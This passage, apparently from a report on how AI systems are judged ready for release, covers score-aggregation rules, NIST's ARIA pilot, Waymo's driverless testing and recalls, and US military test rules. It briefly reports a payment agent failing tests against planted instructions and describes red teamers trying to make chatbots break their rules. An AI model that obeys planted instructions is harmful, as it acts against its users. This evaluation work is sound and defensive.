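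The classifier applies a cap only when the description mentions a weakness. This is fair when the only evidence is a short summary, but in an approval process it would reward developers for leaving problems out. The ProofAgent Index has a safer rule, which blocks release until the developer supplies any missing evidence.

A lowest-score rule also needs every score to be on the same scale. The payment agent's lowest pass rate is 96 per cent, for handing doubtful cases to a person, which meets the 95 per cent standard. Its pass rate for planted instructions is higher, at 97 per cent, but falls short of a much stricter standard. An evaluator who looked only at the lowest rate would miss this failure.

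### Separate minimums

Evaluators can avoid this mistake by comparing each result with its own standard and blocking any system that misses one. The payment agent meets three of its standards but not the one for planted instructions, so they would block it.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, illustrate the rule with a robot that delivers meals in a care home. Its weighted average across eight dimensions is 857, with safety and explaining its decisions counting double. However, it scores only 720 for generalisation (how well it copes with tasks and places unlike those in its training), below the minimum of 750, so it receives a conditional result and must work under closer supervision. If it had scored zero for generalisation, with the other scores unchanged, it would still have averaged 785.

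All of these scores are made up, and Eide and Holt did not test a robot. Their draft scheme requires minimums only for the two double-weighted dimensions, but it lets reviewers add other minimums if they publish them before the evaluation. Without that condition, a reviewer could see the scores and then choose a minimum that gave the desired result.

The scheme also requires evidence from the place where the robot will work. To earn more independence in the care home, the robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently, a robot that needed them three times as often as the standard allows would still have a one-in-five chance of qualifying. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated these thresholds.

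One way to allow for luck is to require that the lower confidence limit, as well as the observed score, meets the standard. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes this for safety-critical uses. It scores a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and sets a minimum for each. The proposal remains a concept, and the paper reports no scores for any actual system. The definitions also need correcting, because the paper defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm but approves only systems that score above a minimum. As written, a system could fail because its risk is too low.

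The payment agent does not demonstrate any of its four standards under this stricter rule, because every lower limit in the table is below the corresponding standard. The reasons differ, and so do the remedies:

- **Planted instructions:** The agent almost certainly falls short. An agent that truly met the 99.5 per cent standard would fail about twice in 400 runs, and the chance of 12 or more failures would be roughly one in a million. The developers need to fix it.
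- **Data leaks:** The test was too small. Even 500 perfect runs would have supported a pass rate of only 99.4 per cent. Testers need 598 runs if none fail, or about 950 if one does.
- **Wrong payments:** The agent narrowly missed. One failure in 500 runs, instead of two, would have been enough.
- **Handovers:** The result is inconclusive. The agent failed eight times in 200 runs, and could have failed at most four times to demonstrate the standard.

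A report that said only "not ready" would hide the difference between an agent that needs repair and one that needs more testing.

Good systems can also fail when they must meet separate minimums. A system with a 90 per cent chance of passing each independent test has a 66 per cent chance of passing all of them if there are four, and a 43 per cent chance if there are eight. Larger tests reduce this problem, as does setting minimums only for threats that justify refusing a system. Saparning would allow weighted averages for low-risk administrative uses, where an unnecessary refusal may do more harm than an occasional error.

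### Hard blocks

The ProofAgent Index also has hard blocks for failures including prohibited uses, critical safety failures, misuse of tools and missing compliance evidence. Any of these caps the agent's score at 64, one point below the minimum for "ready with caveats". The software reports the uncapped score as well, so that developers can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

The trial provides little evidence about whether the blocks help. Six of the twelve configurations triggered one, but all six already scored below 57, so the limit of 64 changed no scores. The paper credits the limit with raising the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, which is impossible if no score changed.

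The usefulness of a hard block depends on how the failure that triggers it is defined. The healthcare agent that scored 80 and failed its exam did not trigger a block, even though the list of triggers includes "insufficient capability" for the level of risk. In a larger trial of 10,000 adversarial turns, agents with the same model and thorough safeguards failed 52 per cent of the time.

Blocks that allow no failures create a different problem, because they give developers a reason to test as little as possible. If any leak of a supplier's data blocked deployment, the payment agent would be blocked for its single leak in 500 runs. But an agent that leaked once in every 1,000 runs on average would have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 runs without a leak, and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 5,000. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the number of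 runs in advance. Hard blocks work best for conditions that an inspector can check with certainty, such as whether the agent has a named owner or can be switched off.

For a system like the payment agent, the most defensible rule sets a separate minimum for each serious threat, with a confidence limit and a few hard blocks. An average is still useful for comparing successive versions of the agent. Evaluators should commit to the rule before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer whose agent is refused certification because of planted instructions could report the pooled 98.6 per cent instead.

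### NIST's ARIA pilot

The rules so far mostly combine scores of a similar kind. NIST has tried to combine fixed tests, deliberate attacks and ordinary use in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot report (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, NIST, 2025) covers seven AI applications from five organisations.

The pilot tested chatbots in three scenarios. NIST's *Real World Matters*, a presentation on the programme, explains that each scenario was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In "TV Spoilers", a chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which represented the protection of private or dangerous information. In "Meal Planner", it had to suggest food suited to a user's diet and preferences, which represented the risk of harmful bias in personalised advice. In "Pathfinder", it had to give travel advice, which represented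 the risk of confident but false statements.

Testers can use harmless stand-ins, such as the ending of a comedy, to attack a chatbot without handling dangerous material. However, a chatbot that protects the ending of a comedy may not protect medical records equally well, so evaluators would need separate evidence before applying the results to sensitive material.

NIST used three kinds of testing. In model testing, an engineer sent each chatbot a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond a certain episode, or for a Fourth of July barbecue menu for someone with coeliac disease. There were three prompts for television, eight for meals and five for travel.

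In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break their rules. A chatbot broke them if it revealed something forbidden or withheld something permitted, so it couldn't pass by refusing every question. In field testing, people used the chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip.

### Annotators and questionnaires

Seven annotators then examined 508 conversations and made 1,582 sets of annotations. They recorded whether a chatbot had broken a rule, whether its information was current and relevant, and how natural the conversation was. They often found it hard to decide whether a chatbot had broken a rule. In 964 annotations on risk, they recorded a violation in 185 and no violation in 445. They couldn't tell in 111, and in the other 223 the question did not apply because of an earlier answer.

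Violations made up 29 per cent of the definite answers. In a smaller set of 267 annotations that NIST describes as "calibrated", they made up 18 per cent. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but the gap is large enough to affect a verdict. If a standard allowed violations in up to 25 per cent of conversations, a chatbot would fail at 29 per cent and pass at 18 per cent.

The testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was. They also said whether they trusted the chatbot and how likely they were to watch the programme, cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. The questionnaires could reveal problems that no annotator would see in a transcript, such as a user's decision not to rely on an answer.

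### Measurement trees and the Contextual Robustness Index

NIST combined these results in a "measurement tree", a structure defined in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The individual observations are at the bottom of the tree. Each point above them summarises the points directly below it, using a rule the designers choose. Suppose the designers group four observations into two pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 2). If every point takes the average, the pairs score 2 and 2, and the top of the tree scores 2. If every point takes the highest value, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the top scores 3.

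Designers can use different rules at different levels. They can also show the whole tree so that readers can trace a score back to the answers that produced it. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and rules can be partially ordered if each rule's results can be ordered. One tree ranks at or below another only if it scores no higher than the other at any point. If each tree scores higher at some point, neither ranks above the other, so nobody has to decide how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

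The pilot's tree produces the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is meant to show how well an application keeps working across realistic settings and users' expectations. NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean more risk. For each of the three kinds of testing, it summarised the annotators' and testers' answers separately, then averaged the two summaries. Model testing had only annotators' answers. The overall score is the highest of the three results.

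Greenberg and colleagues present trees for three of the applications, drawing on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and annotations of 196 sessions.

| Kind of testing | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

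NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. The table can't show, for instance, that the travel planner is safer than the meal planner.

The choice of rule for combining results within a column can change the score considerably. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, where the samples were small, because the rule takes the highest score. Averaging its three results would have given 4.16. Field testers were much happier with the planner than the model testing score suggests, and Greenberg and colleagues give several possible reasons. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the chatbot may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. Taking the highest score is cautious, but it can let the smallest and least reliable test decide the result.

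The TV chatbot's overall score of 4.29 is misleading in a different way. It comes from field testing, where users found the chatbot unhelpful and incomplete but reported no spoilers. Under red teaming, the annotators' score for broken rules was 5.40, but averaging reduced this to 3.55 for red teaming as a whole, which had no effect on the overall score. Someone who saw only the overall score could conclude that the chatbot needed better answers and overlook its weakness against attackers, which is visible in the full tree.

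All three applications also scored about 7.4 in field testing for including superfluous information. This is each application's highest field-testing score, but it is hidden in the overall results for the same reason.

### What the pilot can support

The trees have no confidence intervals, so they can't show whether a difference between two scores is more than chance. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the trees to describe applications, not to rank them. After the testing was over, NIST decided which questions would count towards the index. In future it may decide this while designing the evaluation, which would leave less room for the results to influence the choice. It also plans to develop ways to weight the answers and to carry uncertainty up through the tree.

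The pilot measured only whether the applications were valid and reliable. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes a plan to cover all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the institute's risk management framework. The NIST evaluation plan also says the first full evaluation will have many more test runs and testers. According to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, the institute intends to publish anonymised conversations after each round. Outsiders could then annotate them and check whether they reached similar scores.

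None of the scores has a pass mark. A CoRIx score of 4.29 describes a chatbot's performance, but no expert has decided whether 4.29 is acceptable for any particular use. ARIA therefore has threat scenarios and test events but lacks the standard that would make it a hybrid readiness measure. This omission is deliberate, as NIST says that ARIA is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

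On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an evaluation like the pilot. An organisation using such an evaluation to approve systems would still have to set its own standards and decide whether a good average score could make up for a chatbot revealing information it should keep secret.

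## What has happened in automated driving?

Unlike NIST's pilot, automated driving has a standard that governments have agreed on. A company has also run driverless taxis for years, so researchers can compare a system's tests before release with a large record of use.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving. At Level 3 on the industry's scale, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. A Level 4 system needs no human driver under the conditions it is designed for.

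### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with the same technical requirements. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UNECE adopted two sets because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. An approval in one participating country will count in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a second treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It becomes binding in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

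The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, with the number still in square brackets, and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the time until entry into force as roughly one month, which is too short. Because the regulation is not yet in force, there is no record of how authorities apply it. The forum entered the separate global regulation in its registry on the day of the vote, with three countries abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

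Under both sets of rules, an ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and must pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and handling hazards from development until long after release. It must also write a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests.

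After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions and any driving outside the operating conditions. The rules also assume that the software does not learn while it drives, so a car can't change its own behaviour after the tests.

### Why the rules have no fixed test

The rules set no maximum crash rate and no list of manoeuvres with pass marks. In March 2026, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

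Part of the appeal is legal because, as Sidley notes, the framework has to work both in countries that approve vehicles in advance and in those where manufacturers certify their own. The approach also has a technical appeal because a motorway system and a city taxi face different dangers. Kusano and colleagues describe the number of situations that a Level 4 system could meet as potentially infinite, so any fixed list would leave out most of them.

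The drawback is that nobody knows how much evidence is enough. In February 2026, a consumer group and the car industry's main US lobby complained about this to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison with a hypothetical driver insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that the standard defines no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence, and that the testing requirements don't specify when a manufacturer has done enough. It also called the rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions" unachievable. That rule can work as a hard block only if authorities can agree on who caused a crash.

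The two groups disagree about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that outside reviewers would also rely on subjective judgement and may lack the technical capacity. These concerns support clearer criteria, but they are a weak reason to leave the judgement to the company that wants to sell the car.

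Officials are still drafting guidance on how to apply the rules. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the human-driver standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver or use a behaviour-based approach. Each company would define "competent and careful" for itself, and an authority would judge the definition. Alphabet's Waymo had published its own definition four years earlier.

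### How Waymo tests collision avoidance

In 2022, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the tests the company used before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests measure how the software responds when someone else does something dangerous, such as running a red light.

Waymo's testers began with scenarios from the company's existing service in the suburbs of Phoenix and looked for ways the new areas differed. Their test vehicles had met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and groups of more than 20 people were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The testers therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. They could leave out roundabouts, which were not part of the new service.

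The scenarios also had to separate good driving from bad, so crashes that any driver would avoid, or that no driver could, were no help. The researchers varied the reaction time of a simulated human driver and checked whether slower reactions led to significantly more failures. Where they couldn't detect a difference, they added scenarios. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

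Engineers then ran the candidate software through every scenario in simulation. Most scenarios used sensor recordings from a test track, so the software had to interpret noisy data from real sensors. Engineers could alter the recordings to bring another vehicle closer or make it faster. For situations too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generated the sensor data by computer.

To check the simulator, testers repeated about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft mannequins. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests did, so that its errors would tend to count against the software. But this check works only with targets that a car can hit safely, so it provides no direct evidence about simulated crashes between vehicles at speed.

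### The attentive driver as a standard

Waymo compares the results with a model driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Researchers based its reaction times on people who were looking at the road when a danger appeared. All real drivers look away sometimes, so the model sets a higher standard than ordinary human driving. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps the best result, which no person can do. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

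The testers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model driver. A crash between vehicles counted as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury was at least 5 per cent. For a child on foot, the threshold was 1.5 per cent. Waymo also gave the model driver quicker reactions in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which made the standard harder to meet in those scenarios.

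The software met each of these separate minimums. Kusano and colleagues don't publish its scores for each group, so outsiders can't tell by how much it passed.

People still had to interpret the results. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. Analysts found that it braked early and hard where the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They considered the new behaviour more cautious, and the software still met the standard, so they made no changes. They may have been right, but they worked for the company that wanted to launch the service.

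Waymo also measured how much its scenarios left out. During road testing, safety drivers sometimes took control, and engineers simulated what would have happened if they had not. The company reviewed 419 of the simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The scenario set, which had taken years to build, did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the testers had not anticipated. Waymo then added new scenarios to the set.

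### From test results to a decision

Passing these tests was only one condition for launch. The tests excluded sensor failures and dangers that the car itself created. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's other methods, including hazard analysis, hardware tests and "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic. Waymo evaluates whether the software avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys traffic rules.

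Each of Waymo's approval decisions covers one configuration of the system, in one type of vehicle, for one use and one set of operating conditions. Waymo reviews the results from all its methods and combines them with "careful safety and engineering judgment". A board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams resolves safety issues and approves new activities. Waymo therefore sets the standard, runs the tests and makes the approval decision. Federal law allows this because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, although states can restrict where the cars drive.

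The company had little driverless experience when it first described this process. By September 2020, its cars had driven 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those miles were driverless. Even if the cars had never crashed in those 74,000 miles, the 3/*n* rule would have shown only that crashes happened less often than about once every 25,000 miles. The company therefore had to base its case for safety mainly on simulation, supervised driving and judgement.

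*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of Waymo's approach, in which the company treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until deployment. Waymo then reviews how the cars perform on the road and refines both the system and the process.

### Crash rates

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The paper also summarises two comparisons of Waymo with human drivers, which cover earlier parts of this mileage.

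| Driverless miles | Comparison | Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | All human drivers | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | All human drivers | Insurance claims for injury | 92% |
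| 25.3 million | People driving newer cars | Insurance claims for property damage | 86% |
| 25.3 million | People driving newer cars | Insurance claims for injury | 90% |

The first comparison, which Kusano and co-authors published in 2024, corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Drivers often settle minor crashes themselves, so without the last correction the human crash rate would look too low. The second comparison used insurance claims, so it did not depend on police reports. It also compared Waymo's cars with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, in case Waymo's were safer only because they are new. The reductions were only two percentage points smaller.

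Kusano and co-authors extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles in 2025 and split it into eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

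Much of this evidence depends on mileage figures that Waymo publishes. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but Consumer Reports points out that a crash count means little without the number of miles driven, and it wants regulators to collect mileage as well.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at intersections. If an ADS covering the same distance has 90 per cent fewer intersection crashes and half as many of the rest, it has 3 at intersections and 35 elsewhere, so the intersection share falls from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. The reductions that Kusano and co-authors found imply such a shift, and the new paper reports that the two approaches give consistent results. But if a company's crashes of every type doubled, its mix would stay the same, so this method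 can't show that an ADS is safer overall.

The choice of human benchmark matters more. These studies compare Waymo with the general driving population, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UN standard and Waymo's own tests both refer to a careful driver, who would also have fewer crashes than average. An 80 per cent reduction is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than ordinary drivers would, but it doesn't establish that they are as safe as a competent and careful driver.

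### How many miles would settle the question?

Deaths are so rare that it takes a long time to learn anything about them from mileage alone. "Driving to Safety", a paper by Kalra and a co-author, makes this argument using the average rate of fatal accidents among US drivers as its standard.

Human drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, an ADS would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Showing an improvement takes far more miles. If an ADS were 20 per cent safer, it would cause about 44 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 55 for human drivers. Chance could easily move the ADS figure by six or seven in either direction, so the difference would be only just detectable.

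*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) noted that Waymo's published statistics did not include enough driving to support a claim about fatal accidents. The company has driven much further since, and at its early 2026 pace would have passed 270 million miles by about the middle of the year. But that figure assumes no deaths and treats every mile as a test of the same system. Waymo has changed its software many times and added new cities and types of road, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the cars now in service.

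Injuries and damage claims are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles were enough to reveal a difference. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, but some failures could be rare and unusually deadly.

### School buses

The recalls reveal failures that the crash rates do not. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo cars were driving past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still crossing the road.

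The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules in Waymo's software, which were to stop for school buses and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), a car could stop for a bus, determine that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on. The recall covered software released on or after 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

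Waymo completed a fix by 17 November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer said the company believed the cars were now better than human drivers around stopped buses. He gave KSAT no figures to support the comparison, which would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered and how often people pass them illegally. BGR reports that the Austin district had already listed at least five violations that occurred after the fix.

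In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is investigating separately.

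A collision test could easily miss this fault, because a car can illegally pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone. Waymo evaluates obedience to traffic rules separately, so the failure lay either in that evaluation or in how the company judged the results. The inadequate fix is harder to excuse, because by then the testers knew exactly which situation to test.

### Floods and freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed but did not stop before a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The company restricted its service in bad weather the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. NHTSA estimated that all of them had the defect. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet at once.

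In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). It had already restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. The San Francisco and Phoenix service that Kusano and colleagues described in 2022 did not include freeways, so the company had extended its operating conditions since.

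The problem persisted into November. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing a fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The same day, Waymo filed a second recall over intersections where police officers direct traffic. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions and then collided with something while the officer was temporarily hidden from view.

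In another incident, in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Waymo had anticipated this danger and had included it in its scenarios since at least 2022. The company says that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. If so, the outcome was consistent with the standard, which allows collisions that the model driver could not avoid either. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and federal investigators are still examining the crash.

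### Did the tests predict the record?

Waymo's software passed its collision tests, and its cars then had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The tests may be good at identifying safe software, or the software may already have been safe and the tests added little. To find out which, researchers would need to know how software that failed the tests performed on the road, and Waymo had good reason not to release any such software.

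Waymo also chose where and when its cars would drive. The service it tested in 2022 kept to roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less. The company can withdraw its cars from flooded streets or freeways, while people often drive to work regardless. Researchers can adjust for location and road type, but it is harder to adjust for trips Waymo decided not to make. The crash rates therefore measure the whole operation, including its restrictions and support staff. They are good evidence that Waymo's service has been safer than ordinary driving in the places it chose, but much weaker evidence that software with the same test results would be safe in a new city or when run by another company.

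The tests also did not forecast a crash rate that anyone could check. Kusano and colleagues did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, because they wanted to compare the software with an attentive driver across many kinds of danger.

The recalls are more direct evidence about the approval process as a whole. Waymo approved software that drove past school buses and into closed freeway lanes, so its tests and judgement together were not enough to prevent these failures. The collision tests were not designed to find such failures, so the recalls don't refute them. But the recalls show that cars with a low crash rate can still repeatedly break the law in ways that might eventually kill someone.

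Waymo could allow a better test of its methods by publishing the software's margin over the model driver in each of the 35 groups before a release. Researchers could then see whether the groups with the narrowest margins later had the worst crash records. Once Regulation No. 185 is in force, authorities could make a similar comparison, because manufacturers will have to give them a safety case before approval and safety data every year afterwards.

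## How do armed forces decide that an AI system is ready?

Armed forces depend on officials who state the requirement, analysts who describe the enemy, and testers who report to the person deciding whether the system is ready. Regulators can compare a driverless car with human drivers because people drive billions of miles every year. Armed forces rarely have a comparable record for a new weapon, and an enemy will look for ways to make it fail.

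*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes a hypothetical targeting aid that helps illustrate this process in the United States. The system combines images, radar data and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and a human operator makes the final decision. It has to run near the front line, where network connections are unreliable. The buyer would be the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, though its older rules keep the earlier name.

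### From requirement to test

The military service that wants the targeting aid states what it must do. A programme office, the team that manages the purchase, turns this need into plans and contracts. The department changed the rules for this step on 15 January 2026, when the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced its previous system for joint requirements, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. (DAU is the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers.)

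In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense warns that requirements for their behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. For example, "recognise enemy vehicles reliably" is too vague to test properly, but a tester could check "recognise 95 per cent of tanks at three kilometres in rain". To avoid problems later, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to get involved early and make sure that a workable test programme could check each requirement.

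Intelligence agencies supply information about the enemy. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the department's independent test authority, has a unit that provides relevant intelligence to test programmes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated for operational tests. Rival countries are also developing weapons faster than the department can build validated models of them. If an enemy had adopted a new kind of camouflage, the targeting aid might pass every test against the old kind and still miss the tanks.

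In developmental tests, which come first, the company and government engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. According to the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and a small change in the input can alter them. It recommends evaluating a model continuously from the start of its development and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs. The guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends assurance cases.

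Operational tests then measure whether military users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedure for AI. Developers and testers share one set of test data, but testers must also keep an independent set that developers never see. None of its examples may appear in the training data, and some must differ from any data the model has processed before. For the targeting aid, the hidden set might include a type of vehicle missing from the training images.

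The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether operators can predict what the system will do, understand its decisions, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Other tests cover attacks on the AI itself, such as "data poisoning", in which an enemy corrupts the data that the model learns from. The programme manager must write down what will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual lists measures such as accuracy but sets no pass marks, so the standard still has to come from the requirement.

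### Who reports and who decides

Each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for systems on its oversight list, which covers the largest programmes and others of special military or political interest. It then reports to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective, suitable for use and able to survive attack. Congress wrote the office's main duties into law in 1983 to help ensure that weapons work in combat, despite competing pressures on the people who buy them.

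A designated official called the decision authority, not DOT&E, decides whether to field the system. This official approves the programme's progress and accepts the remaining risk. The official may field a targeting aid that DOT&E considers inadequate, but Congress can read DOT&E's assessment.

Weapons that choose their own targets face additional reviews. DoD Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a system before formal development begins. It needs a second approval before fielding, from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition. The targeting aid leaves the choice of target to a person, so it would not meet this definition.

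The rules differ in how much force they have and in what they cover:

| Document | Subject | Status | Important exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Binding, though DOT&E can approve exceptions | Generative AI and reinforcement learning |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Developmental tests | Guidance | Generative AI, which it leaves to later editions |
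| Guidebook on autonomous systems | Developmental tests | Guidance | Decision aids that do not physically act |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binding | AI that is not part of a weapon system |

The guidebook on autonomous systems reports that 58 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have endorsed a 2023 declaration calling for rigorous tests throughout a military AI system's life. Russia and China have not endorsed it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case, which is a type of assurance case, for equipment it brings into service, while the US guidebook only recommends assurance cases.

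### A targeting programme on paper

Lugo and Davis examined whether the rules tell a programme office enough to buy AI well. They took the targeting aid through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as "explicit" if a rule or required document gave direct instructions, "partial" if the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was no meaningful guidance.

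| Concern | Rating | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | How to record the origin, labelling and version of the training data |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | Little, if the programme office finds the supplementary guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to the exact data, model and software behind it |
| Management after fielding | Partial | When declining performance should lead to retraining or a new approval |
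| Human oversight | Partial | How to check, before development begins, that operators will be able to override the system |

They also took an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps. The rules were generally adequate for it, which suggests that the gaps come from the demands of AI rather than from a general lack of detail in the rules.

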